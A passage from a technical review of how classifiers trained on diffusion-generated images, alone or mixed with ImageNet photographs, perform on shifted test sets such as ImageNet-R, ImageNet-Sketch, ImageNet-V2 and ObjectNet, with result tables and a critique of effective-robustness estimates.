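Experimenters can generate as many training images as their computing budget allows. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, trained classifiers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on sets of 125,000 to 64 million generated images. Their standard classifier was ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and relates them to one another. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse. Imagen generates pixels directly, while Muse fills in a grid of visual codes that a decoder turns into an image. Imagen and Muse were Google models that the public could not download.

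The first experiments compared 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale at 1.3 million images. The best prompts were captions of real photographs. BLIP-2, a captioning model, produced them from the ImageNet training set, and each was preceded by the class name, as in "Tench, a man holding a fish". With Stable Diffusion and a guidance scale of 2, captions gave 55.0% accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 49.9% for the 80 CLIP templates and 47.8% for class names. The classifier saw no real images in training, but the captions could only be made with access to ImageNet and carried information about what its photographs contain.

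Fan and colleagues then measured how the loss on real validation photographs fell as the generated set grew. The loss is low when a model gives high probability to the correct class. For a training set of D images, it roughly followed a power law,

L(D) = L(D₀) × (D₀/D)^k,

where D₀ is 1.3 million, about the size of ImageNet-1K. Taking logarithms gives

log L(D) = log L(D₀) − k (log D − log D₀),

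which is a straight line with slope −k. Each doubling of the training set multiplies the loss by 2^(−k). If k were 0.3, for example, a doubling would reduce the loss by 19%. The relation held from 0.125 million to 4 million generated images. Real photographs gave a steeper line than any of the generated sets, so each doubling of the real data was worth more.

Above 4 million images, the improvement slowed. Fan and colleagues suspected that ViT-B was too small to use the extra images, so they retrained the best Stable Diffusion and Imagen configurations with the larger ViT-L. The loss was lower, and the scaling line stayed roughly straight up to 8 million images. The classifier's size therefore explains some of the slowdown, and the scores at 64 million images are not the best that training on the generator's images could achieve.

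A much larger training set did not make up for unsuitable generation settings. Using class names as prompts and Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale of 7.5, Fan and colleagues got 28.9% accuracy on ImageNet-R from 64 million images. With a guidance scale of 2, they got 41.0% from 1 million.

### Where generated images overtook real ones

The appendix to the same paper gives accuracy on four shifted test sets. The table shows selected results, all for ViT-B and 1,000 classes.

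| Training images | Millions | R | Sketch | V2 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1 | 40.3% | 29.4% | 66.7% | 15.6% |
| Real photographs | 1.3 | 42.2% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 1 | 52.9% | 33.5% | 40.4% | 5.1% |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 4 | 66.4% | 42.6% | 47.4% | 9.5% |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 64 | 69.3% | 44.7% | 49.6% | 11.5% |
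| Stable Diffusion, captions | 1 | 35.7% | 19.5% | 45.3% | 7.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, captions | 4 | 48.4% | 28.6% | 52.7% | 12.5% |
| Stable Diffusion, captions | 64 | 53.2% | 32.2% | 55.0% | 16.0% |
| Imagen, captions | 1 | 39.4% | 19.6% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Imagen, captions | 8 | 51.0% | 27.3% | 58.7% | 16.4% |
| Muse, captions | 1 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 44.1% | 7.7% |
| Muse, captions | 8 | 53.2% | 35.6% | 51.0% | 15.7% |

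With the 80 templates, classifiers trained on 1 million generated images scored 12.6 points higher on ImageNet-R and 4.1 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch than those trained on 1 million photographs. Training on generated images also gave better results at every smaller set size tested. So training only on generated images can work better for renditions and sketches than training on the same number of photographs, even with all 1,000 classes. This is strong evidence that the number of classes is not the main reason for the reversal in the ResNet-50 results, although the network and the augmentation also differed.

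When the prompts were captions, classifiers needed more generated images to match one trained on the full real dataset, and the number depended on the generator. Classifiers trained on Muse images outperformed the real-data classifier with 1 million images on ImageNet-R and 2 million on ImageNet-Sketch. Those trained on Stable Diffusion images needed 2 million on ImageNet-R and 32 million on ImageNet-Sketch. Those trained on Imagen images never outperformed it on ImageNet-Sketch, though Imagen gave the best results on ordinary photographs.

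On ImageNet-V2, no generated set came close to the full real dataset. Classifiers needed 64 million images generated by Stable Diffusion from captions to reach 55.0% accuracy, while half a million photographs gave 55.7%. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection method, so the real training images suit it almost ideally, and generated images with the wrong species or an unnatural texture only lower accuracy there. Generated images can help more on renditions, because ImageNet's annotators left out most drawings and paintings.

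This also explains why templates do better on some test sets and captions on others. Many of the 80 templates, which Bansal and Grover also used, ask for renditions, while captions of photographs make the images more like photographs. With 4 million images, templates were 18 points better than captions on ImageNet-R and 14 points better on ImageNet-Sketch, but about 5 points worse on ImageNet-V2 and 3 points worse on ImageNet-A. Fan and colleagues conclude that careful prompting could bring further gains on unfamiliar kinds of images, but the templates may simply have made the test images more familiar to the classifier.

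Style words explain only part of the performance, however. A classifier trained on 1 million images generated from class names alone scored 41.0% on ImageNet-R, about the same as one trained on real photographs. On sketches it scored 23.0%, 6.4 points below the real-trained model. Adding the templates raised accuracy clearly above the real-trained model's on ImageNet-R and slightly above it on sketches.

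### Comparing models with equal ordinary accuracy

Fan and colleagues also trained ViT-B on small portions of the real dataset, so effective robustness can be estimated without extrapolating a baseline. The models below all score about 45% on ImageNet-V2, which is used here to measure ordinary accuracy.

| Training images | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million real photographs | 45.1% | 19.6% | 10.2% | 3.6% |
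| 1 million generated from captions | 45.3% | 35.7% | 19.5% | 7.2% |
| 2 million generated from templates | 45.1% | 61.9% | 39.7% | 7.5% |
| 8 million generated from class names | 44.9% | 50.4% | 31.0% | 8.0% |

The models trained only on generated images, all from Stable Diffusion, are far ahead on renditions and sketches. Even when the prompts are captions, they lead by 16 points on ImageNet-R and 9 on ImageNet-Sketch, so the lead does not depend on prompts that name renditions.

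The generated-only models are also ahead on ImageNet-A, by a small margin at this level of accuracy and a larger one among better models. A model trained on half a million real photographs scored 55.7% on ImageNet-V2 and 5.8% on ImageNet-A, while one trained on 64 million images generated from captions scored 55.0% and 16.0%. The low ImageNet-A scores of generated-only models therefore seem to come from their weakness on photographs in general, rather than a particular weakness on hard ones.

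The comparison favours the generated-only models, because ImageNet-V2, like the ImageNet validation set, resembles the real training photographs. Some of their apparent robustness would disappear with a more neutral test of ordinary accuracy. Only a very large correction would remove a gap like the one between 19.6% and 61.9%, but the gaps on ImageNet-A are small enough to be in doubt.

Enlarging the generated set tests whether a shortfall comes from having too few images. On ImageNet-V2 it evidently does not, at least with ViT-B and these generators. But the test does not cleanly isolate the effect of adding images, because models also trained for longer on larger sets, from 95,000 steps at 1 million images to 285,000 at 4 million. The real dataset has only 1.3 million photographs, so any win for generated images at 4 or 64 million is over a much smaller real set, and 4 million real photographs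 might have done better still.

### Classes that the generator cannot draw

To find out why generated images scaled worse than photographs, Fan and colleagues fitted the power law separately to each of the 1,000 classes and compared each class's value of k with the recognisability and diversity of its Stable Diffusion images. To measure recognisability, they used a classifier trained on real photographs to label 50,000 generated images and calculated an F1 score for each class. The score is high when the classifier finds most images of the class and rarely gives its label to others. They measured diversity as the spread of a class's images in the same classifier's internal representation.

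As the training set grew, accuracy tended to improve faster on classes whose generated images were more recognisable, while diversity within a class made almost no difference. On some classes, including bighorn sheep and spotlight, the model trained only on generated images beat the one trained on real images with fewer than a million images in the whole training set. On others, its accuracy was low at first and hardly improved, because most of the additional images also showed the wrong thing. Fan and colleagues consider the image generator's inability to draw certain classes the main reason for the overall shortfall.

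Each generator's list has 40 such classes. Night snake, eastern hog-nosed snake, European green lizard, tape player and keyboard space bar appear on all three lists. Other failures are specific to a generator. Nineteen of the 40 classes for Muse are dog breeds, while the list for Imagen has none. The classes are therefore unlikely to be impossible to learn from pictures, and a different generator would fix many of the failures.

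The evidence for the explanation is a correlation, and recognisability was measured with a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. That classifier may reject a correct picture of a snake because the picture doesn't look like ImageNet. Some of the labels also overlap. Imagen's list includes "desktop computer", "monitor" and "CRT monitor", which could all describe the same photograph.

If the explanation is right, it may help account for the good results on ImageNet-R. Its creators favoured classes with many renditions and few lookalikes, which a generator trained on web images can probably draw well. The advantage of template-based images was much smaller on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes, including the snakes and the space bar.

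### Generating harder images during training

By 2025, researchers had begun to choose generated images that were still difficult for the classifier. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on an ordinary generated set until its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving. They then generate images for which its predictions are uncertain, add them to the set, and continue training, repeating this cycle several times.

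Uncertainty here means the entropy of the classifier's predictions. If p(y) is the probability that it gives to class y for an image,

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

The entropy H is zero when the classifier assigns all its probability to one class and reaches its maximum, ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, when it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes. At each step of the diffusion process, the program estimates the finished image, computes H for that estimate, and adjusts the image in the direction that increases H. A setting ω controls the strength of the adjustment. For "school bus", this produced odd colours and greyscale images early in training, and unusual shapes and viewpoints later.

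On ImageNet-100, making the generated images more difficult by raising ω improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it, probably because the most uncertain images include many bad ones. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues derive this pattern mathematically for a linear classifier. They keep a training example x only if |x·w| is below some threshold, where w is the direction of a provisional classifier, so that only examples near its decision boundary remain. A moderately strict threshold reduces the number of examples needed for a given accuracy, but a very strict one discards too many.

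Their main experiments used ViT-B, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and class names as prompts.

| Training images | Classes | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 100 | 88.5% | 76.4% | 37.1% | 60.8% | 33.5% |
| 1.9 million generated | 100 | 74.3% | 66.3% | 52.0% | 76.6% | 25.9% |
| Real photographs | 1,000 | 82.6% | 70.9% | 32.5% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| 9.1 million generated | 1,000 | 55.1% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 57.2% | 13.4% |

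The generated-only models again led on sketches and renditions and trailed on both sets of natural photographs. Both experiments used the same type of prompt, network and method, so comparing them helps show the effect of the number of classes. With 1,000 classes instead of 100, the lead shrank from 14.9 points to 3.5 on sketches and from 15.8 to 12.6 on renditions, while the deficit on ImageNet-A grew from 7.6 points to 16.0. More classes make generated-only training less competitive, especially on sketches, where similar classes remain in the test. Some of the change may be due to the number of generated images per class, which fell from about 19,000 to 9,100.

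The 9.1 million images gave better results on every test set than the 64 million class-name images of Fan and colleagues, including 13.4% against 9.4% on ImageNet-A. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared their results only with earlier work that used class names. The template-based images do considerably better than the 9.1 million on renditions and sketches, at 66.4% and 42.6% with only 4 million images, and the 64 million caption-based images do better on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. For these test sets, the content of the prompts seems to matter at least as much as choosing difficult images.

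It is also unclear how much of the improvement on shifted images comes from choosing difficult training images. In a controlled comparison on ImageNet-1K, the method used 640,000 generated images to surpass the best accuracy that ordinary generation reached with 13 million, but the test images were ordinary photographs. The scores on sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A are reported alongside results from other papers that used different training schedules.

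The method uses accuracy on real, labelled validation photographs to decide when to generate more images, which could tune the model to the validation set. To check for this, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tested the final 1,000-class model on the real ImageNet training photographs, which they had not used in training. Its accuracy was 55.7%, slightly higher than on the validation set.

### Newer generators

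All of these experiments used generators from 2022 and 2023. Newer generators follow prompts more closely and make more convincing pictures, but they don't seem to make better training data. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tried four generators and kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it worked best. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared 13 generators and found that, with class names as prompts, accuracy on real photographs tended to fall as the generators got newer.

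They trace much of this to a lack of variety. They used CLIP features to measure coverage, the share of real photographs with at least one generated image close by. In many of the worst training sets, the images clustered around a few typical photographs and left the rest uncovered. Prompting with detailed captions of real photographs, written by a language model, increased coverage and accuracy, especially for generators that did badly with class names.

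Captions did little to improve fine texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep an object's shape but remove its colour and texture, and others that were limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches. The gap between models trained only on generated images and those trained on real images was much smaller with depth maps than with patches. Models apparently learn shape better than texture from generated images.

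Part of the texture problem arises in the autoencoder, the component that compresses images and turns the diffusion process's output into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a classifier on the output. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5% on unaltered photographs, but from 51.6% to 37.6% on images filtered to leave only fine detail.

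The difference between shape and texture may be another reason for the good results on sketches. A line drawing has hardly any natural texture, so a classifier that has learned texture badly loses less accuracy on sketches than on photographs. The experiment tested only photographs, so it does not show whether newer generators, whose images have poorer texture and less variety, would keep the advantage that Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave on sketches and renditions.

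## Experiments that add generated images to real ones

Classifiers trained only on generated images do well on drawings but poorly on photographs. Training on both generated images and real photographs might give a classifier the strengths of each.

### Three training sets and five networks

Bansal and Grover compared training on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet-1K, on 1.3 million generated images, and on both together. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 80 CLIP templates, which took about ten days on five graphics cards. They trained five convolutional networks from scratch on each set, with three random seeds and 40 passes through the data. The networks were ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101 (ResNeXt is a later variant of ResNet), and two small networks designed to need little computation, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet-V2.

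The paper gives exact scores for ResNeXt-50.

| Training images | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4% | 25.0% | 42.2% | 68.5% | 40.6% |
| Generated | 32.4% | 21.6% | 37.4% | 26.2% | 19.4% |
| Real and generated | 78.4% | 40.1% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 39.4% |

Adding the generated images raised accuracy by 15.1 points on sketches and 14.0 on renditions, without lowering it on the ImageNet validation photographs. Training on either half of the training set alone gives much lower scores than these. A plausible explanation is that the classifier learns to tell similar classes apart from the photographs, and learns what those classes look like as drawings and toys from the generated images.

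On the two sets of shifted photographs, ResNeXt-50 did slightly worse with the generated images than without them, losing 2.0 points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.2 on ObjectNet. Averaged over all five networks, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by about one point, so the other four must have gained an average of about 1.5 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 1 point, so changes of this size are hard to tell from chance. Bansal and Grover write that mixed training matches or beats real images on every shifted test set, which is true of the averages but not of ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-V2.

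Better generation settings might have produced larger gains. Fan and colleagues used the same 80 templates and Stable Diffusion with a guidance scale of 2, and reached 49.9% on ImageNet from generated images alone, compared with 32.4% for Bansal and Grover. Bansal and Grover used the default settings of a popular software library, which probably means a guidance scale of 7.5 and less varied images. The networks and training recipes differed too, so guidance may explain only part of the gap.

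Adding generated images to the real training images raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 by only 1.25 points, from 20.5% to 21.75%. Training on generated images alone gave 3.3%.

### Expected accuracies below zero

Bansal and Grover also report effective robustness. The scores for ImageNet-C come from an appendix, and the others are averages over the five networks.

| Test set | Generated-only training | Mixed training |
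|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 37.8 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 45.3 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| ObjectNet | 49.9 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 25.5 | 1.3 |

Generated-only training has by far the highest of these robustness scores, but its classifiers are less accurate. On ObjectNet, where it scores best, the generated-only ResNeXt-50 recognises fewer than half as many photographs as the real-trained one. Bansal and Grover conclude that training on generated images alone increases effective robustness but lowers accuracy, and that mixing real and generated images strikes a good balance between the two.

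The generated-only scores do not stand up to a simple check. Subtracting a score from the observed accuracy recovers the expected accuracy. For ImageNet-C, this gives

3.3% − 25.5 points = −22.2%.

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and an expected accuracy of zero would have given a score of 3.3. For ObjectNet, the same subtraction gives 19.4 − 49.9 = −30.5%. This figure is approximate because 19.4% is the accuracy of ResNeXt-50 alone and 49.9 is an average over five networks.

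The negative values arise because Bansal and Grover fitted a straight line to the raw accuracies of standard classifiers. Networks like these typically score between 70% and 80% on ImageNet when they learn from its photographs, and a straight line works well enough over such a short range. The generated-only models score about 30%, roughly 40 points below it. If the real-trained ResNeXt-50 lies on the ObjectNet line, the slope of that line is

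(40.6 + 30.5) / (78.4 − 32.4) ≈ 1.55.

Each point lost on ImageNet therefore lowers the expected ObjectNet accuracy by about 1.5 points. The line falls below zero when ImageNet accuracy is under about 52%.

A line on the logit scale cannot fall below zero. To see roughly what difference this makes, we can keep the slope at the real-trained ResNeXt-50's scores and draw the line on that scale instead. The derivative of logit(p) is 1/(p(1−p)), so with ordinary accuracy x = 0.784 and ObjectNet accuracy y = 0.406, the slope becomes

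w = 1.55 × x(1−x) / (y(1−y)) = 1.55 × 0.169 / 0.241 ≈ 1.09.

The expected ObjectNet accuracy of a standard model that scores 32.4% on ImageNet is then

expit(logit(0.406) + 1.09 × (logit(0.324) − logit(0.784))) = expit(−2.58) ≈ 7%.

The table shows the same calculation for the other natural test sets. The last two columns are rough estimates because they are based on one network and on a slope back-calculated from published averages.

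| Test set | Observed accuracy | Expected, raw line | Expected, logit line | Effective robustness, logit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 21.6% | −16.2% | 6% | 16 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.4% | −7.9% | 14% | 24 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 26.2% | 17.1% | 27% | −1 |
| ObjectNet | 19.4% | −30.5% | 7% | 12 |

Generated-only training still looks robust on renditions and sketches, though the scores are about half as large. The advantage disappears on ImageNet-V2 and shrinks from 50 points to about 12 on ObjectNet, which drops from first place to third. The 12 points are also doubtful, because the baseline line predicts ObjectNet accuracy less well for weak models and ImageNet accuracy understates the ability of a classifier that has never seen ImageNet photographs.

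The scores for mixed training are much less exposed to this problem. The mixed models are about as accurate on ImageNet as the real-trained ones, so the line is not extrapolated beyond the data it was fitted to. ResNeXt-50's ImageNet accuracy did not change, so the slope of the line makes no difference and the change in effective robustness equals the change in accuracy: 15.1 points on sketches, 14.0 on renditions, −2.0 on ImageNet-V2 and −1.2 on ObjectNet. The published average gain in effective robustness on ObjectNet is 2.3 points, but the average gain in accuracy is only about one point, which suggests that some of the other networks lost a little accuracy on ImageNet.

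ImageNet accuracy does not capture how much the mixed models improve on generated images, which include sketches, cartoons and toys. Bansal and Grover generated another 50,000 images from the same templates and used them as a test set. A ResNeXt-101 trained on real images scored 55.9% on it, and one trained on both real and generated images scored 89.0%. On real validation photographs their scores were close, at 79.3% and 80.4%. Shi and colleagues added a second in-distribution test set when they evaluated web-trained models. Doing the same here with the generated images would probably raise the expected accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and so lower the mixed models' effective robustness scores.

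### Is it just a larger training set?

The mixed training set is twice as large as either of the others, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

Bansal and Grover tested whether generated images help only by making the training set larger. They kept the total at 1.3 million images and replaced a growing share of the photographs with generated images. They trained ResNeXt-50 on each mixture with three seeds and averaged accuracy over ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The average rose at first as the generated share grew, so generated images can improve accuracy even when they replace photographs.

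The average fell by about 15 points when the share of generated images rose from 75% to 100%. In the main experiment, a ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated images averages 26% on the four test sets, so a mixture with 25% real images would score about 41%. The model trained on all 1.3 million photographs averages 44%, so about 325,000 photographs are enough to recover most of the accuracy lost by training only on generated images. However, large changes on sketches and renditions could dominate this average, so the experiment does not show that accuracy on ObjectNet would rise under a fixed budget.

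In the same experiment, effective robustness rose steadily as the share of generated images increased to 100%, even as accuracy collapsed. A steep line through raw accuracies would produce this pattern. Once a model's ImageNet accuracy falls well below that of the standard models, its expected accuracy can fall faster than its observed accuracy, which raises its effective robustness.

A smaller experiment on ImageNet-100 combined 25%, 50% or 100% of the photographs with different numbers of generated images, up to twice the size of the full real set. Adding more of either kind improved average accuracy under distribution shift. Accuracy was still improving when there were twice as many generated images as photographs, at least with a set of 130,000 photographs.

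### Comparison with hand-designed augmentation

If generated images help mainly by adding unusual colours and textures, altering the photographs with less computation might work as well. Bansal and Grover compared generated images with two such methods on ImageNet-100. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper as ImageNet-R, sends each photograph through an image-processing network with randomly distorted weights and internal signals. The object usually keeps its shape but takes on strange colours and textures. PixMix blends photographs with fractals and other complex patterns. For all three methods, the training set contained the original 130,000 photographs and an equal number of new images. The scores are averages over ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101.

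| Training images (ImageNet-100) | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 85.7% | 28.4% | 49.8% | 74.8% | 42.3% |
| Real and PixMix | 85.3% | 32.7% | 56.6% | 73.7% | 43.9% |
| Real and DeepAugment | 86.7% | 45.2% | 67.2% | 76.5% | 44.9% |
| Real and generated | 86.8% | 48.4% | 71.2% | 76.0% | 47.5% |

DeepAugment achieved more than 80% of the improvement that generated images brought on sketches and renditions, without a text-to-image model or any new pictures of the objects. On ImageNet-V2, it did slightly better. Most of the benefit in this experiment could therefore come from making the classifier depend less on natural colour and texture, rather than from showing it new drawings and toys. Alternatively, two different mechanisms may happen to give gains of similar size. Training on real, DeepAugment and generated images together would help decide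 between these explanations, because if DeepAugment and generated images work the same way, using both should help little more than using one.

PixMix also doubled the training set, but it gained only 4.3 points on sketches, compared with 20.0 for generated images. This suggests that the content of the added images matters much more than their number.

Classifiers trained with added generated images scored higher than those trained with DeepAugment, by 3.2 points on sketches, 4.0 on renditions and 2.6 on ObjectNet. The renditions result covers only 19 classes and the ObjectNet result only 13, so the ranking might not hold with all 1,000.

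Generated images that closely resemble the existing photographs seem to add very little. *Real-Fake* (2023) adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the ImageNet training set and started each generation from the encoding of a real photograph instead of pure noise. Adding 1.3 million of these images to the real ones raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9% on ImageNet, from 28.1% to 29.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39.4% to 40.5% on ImageNet-R. The training set doubled, as in Bansal and Grover's experiment, but the gains on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were less than a tenth as large.

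*Real-Fake* also tested ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 8.1% to 9.0%, a difference of fewer than 70 photographs. This small change is weak evidence of how more varied generated images would affect accuracy on this test set.

Large gains on renditions are also possible without adding images. Faghri, Pouransari and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforce Data, Multiply Impact*, kept the ImageNet photographs and replaced their labels. They ran 400 randomly altered versions of each photograph through a group of four large classifiers that had first learned from Instagram pictures, and stored the group's ten highest class probabilities for each version. A new classifier then learned to reproduce these probabilities. For ResNet-50, this added 1.7 points on ImageNet, 3.5 on ImageNet-V2 and 10.0 on ImageNet-R. The new labels gave the classifier knowledge from a large web collection, as generated images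 do through their pixels. In Bansal and Grover's experiment, by contrast, mixed training barely changed the ImageNet-V2 score.

### Larger generated sets and more varied prompts

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, confirmed the gains on sketches and renditions with different prompts, networks and training methods. They asked the language model GPT-3.5 to describe possible surroundings, lighting and camera angles for each class. They generated half of their images as photographs from these descriptions. For the other half, they replaced the word "photograph" with one of 60 art styles. They used a guidance scale of 2 and did not adapt the generator to ImageNet.

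Yu and colleagues also gave the classifier separate batch normalization layers for real and generated images. These layers rescale a ResNet's internal signals using their mean and variance. Real and generated images have different statistics, so a shared mean and variance suit neither very well. At test time, the classifier used only the layers for real images. With 2.4 million generated images, this raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 78.9%. Odunlami and colleagues found that images from newer generators such as FLUX.2 still differ statistically from real ones.

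The table shows the gains, in percentage points, over training on real images alone. DeiT is a family of vision transformers, here in three sizes.

| Network | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +2.5 | +2.9 | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| ResNet-101 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +5.4 | +4.1 |
| ResNet-152 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +3.6 | +4.2 |
| DeiT-S | +2.4 | +3.0 | +13.8 | +11.8 |
| DeiT-B | +1.2 | +1.8 | +11.3 | +9.7 |
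| DeiT-L | +1.3 | +0.6 | +10.1 | +9.5 |

Every network improved on every test set, and the gains were again largest on sketches and renditions. On these two sets, the transformers gained about twice as much as the ResNets, perhaps because transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually need more varied training data. Within each family, larger networks tended to gain less.

Only the gains that Yu and colleagues report can be compared with other papers' results. Their ResNet-50 trained on real images scores 24.6% on ImageNet-R, while the usual figure is about 36%, so they probably let the classifier choose among all 1,000 classes instead of the 200 in the test. Its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is 72.2%, less than five points below its ImageNet accuracy. The usual drop is 11 to 14 points, so they may have used one of the easier versions of that set. Such differences also make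 it risky to conclude that their method works less well on renditions than Bansal and Grover's.

The two studies do differ in their gains on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Yu and colleagues used far more generated images, and ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy kept rising until generated images outnumbered photographs by about six to one. Each training batch still contained roughly equal numbers of both. When they raised the share of generated images in each batch to 70%, accuracy fell.

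Adding generated images improves accuracy on ordinary photographs most when real training images are scarce. With 100 photographs per class, adding 2.4 million generated images raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 13.1 points, from 47.8% to 61.0%. With 500 per class, the gain was 5.1 points. Fan and colleagues saw the same trend with CLIP models. They paired each caption with both a real and a generated image and chose one of the two at random at each step, so the extra images did not lengthen training. Average accuracy on 15 other classification datasets rose from 9.9% to 16.5% with one million captions, but only from 65.7% to 66.1% with 371 million. Neither experiment measured accuracy on sketches or renditions, whose styles even a large set of ordinary photographs cannot supply.

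### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of generated images in which a style or weather effect, such as cartoon drawing or snow, grows gradually stronger. In an experiment reported in the appendix, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet was trained further on an equal mixture of ImageNet photographs and these images, which were made with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on the renditions in ImageNet-R but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on the photographs in the ImageNet validation set.

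A gain of ten points from further training alone is impressive, since most mixed-training experiments start from scratch. But the comparison doesn't include a network given the same further training on photographs only. The original ResNet-50 was trained with a carefully tuned recipe, and more training with different settings could have lowered its ImageNet accuracy regardless of what the images showed. The test set also includes several artistic styles, so the classifier was again trained on renditions before it was tested on ImageNet-R.

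Other recent work asks which generated images are worth keeping. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, start from a large pool of images made by EDM2, a diffusion model that learned from ImageNet itself and takes class labels instead of text. For every real photograph, they find the most similar other photograph in its class. Photographs that are the closest match for at least one other count as typical, and the rest as less typical. Each generated image then receives a score for its similarity to a real photograph and for its distance from the typical look of the class:

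score = α × diversity + (1 − α) × similarity, with α = 0.5 in the main experiments.

They pick the highest-scoring images separately for typical and less typical photographs, so that the selection includes unusual members of a class.

A ResNet-50 trained on one million real images reached 69.3% on ImageNet. Adding three million randomly chosen generated images raised this to 72.1%, and adding three million selected ones raised it to 73.3%. Selecting the images that CLIP scored as the best match for their class name gave only 71.0%, worse than choosing at random. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP gives typical images higher scores, and a training set without the unusual ones is less varied. The 69.3% baseline is low for a ResNet-50, so some of the improvement might disappear with a better training recipe.

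The same paper tests the models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-C and two sets of validation photographs that a program turned into drawings and cartoons. Models trained on the images its method selected did better than those trained on images chosen by the other methods. The paper reports these results only in charts, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with the earlier gains. The results also compare only ways of selecting from one pool of images that resemble ImageNet, so they cannot show whether a 2026 text-to-image model would repeat the 15-point gains obtained with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

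Much of the current research on mixed training uses small datasets instead. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) reimplemented several methods for such datasets because earlier papers had used incompatible data splits, generators, classifiers and training schedules. Methods also differ in how they add images. Some append generated images to the real ones, which lengthens each pass through the data, while others swap a real image for a generated one with a fixed probability, which keeps the length the same. Gains from appending may partly reflect longer training, as in Bansal and Grover's main experiment.

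The generators in these studies are also often old. Li and colleagues mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with some tests of newer versions. *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification via Mask-Guided Reference Attention* (Oh, Koh and Jeong, 2026) did the same, using small collections of birds, flowers, cars, aircraft and pets. It tested distribution shift on Waterbirds, which places birds on misleading backgrounds. This is closer than sketches are to the difficulty of some ImageNet-A photographs, but Waterbirds contains only birds. Bansal and Grover's 2023 result is still the main evidence on how mixed training affects ObjectNet performance.

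## Experiments that change the prompt or the generator

When classifiers are trained on real and generated images together, their gains on sketches and renditions might come from the wording of the prompts, what the generator learned from the web, or the extra training that a larger dataset brings. Bansal and Grover ran several experiments on ImageNet-100 that help separate these causes. They kept the 130,000 photographs and the classifiers the same, always added 130,000 generated images, and changed only how they generated those images.

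### Asking for photographs or for renditions

The table shows what happened when they changed the prompt given to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores are averages over ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101.

| Prompt for the added images | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added images | 85.7% | 28.6% | 49.8% | 74.8% | 42.3% |
| "a photo of a {class}" | 87.4% | 35.7% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 44.9% |
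| "a rendition of a {class}" | 87.4% | 46.3% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 46.5% |
| 80 templates | 86.8% | 48.4% | 71.2% | 76.0% | 47.5% |

Prompting only for photographs gained 7.1 points on sketches, which is 36% of the 19.8 points gained with the 80 templates. The share was 45% on renditions (9.7 of 21.4 points) and 50% on ObjectNet (2.6 of 5.2). So a substantial part of the benefit did not require prompting for drawings. But Stable Diffusion sometimes produces illustrations without being prompted to, and Bansal and Grover did not count how many of the "photo" images were photographs. The 36% and 45% are therefore best read as upper limits on the share of the gain that comes from generated photographs.

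The single template "a rendition of a {class}" achieved 89% of the gain on sketches and 84% on renditions. The 80 templates did slightly better, although fewer than half name something other than a photograph. Variety of style seems to matter as well as the number of renditions.

The earlier comparison with DeepAugment also depends on the prompt. DeepAugment's 45.2% on sketches and 67.2% on renditions are about the same as the scores for the "rendition" template and well above those for the "photo" template. Generated images clearly beat DeepAugment only when the prompts named many styles.

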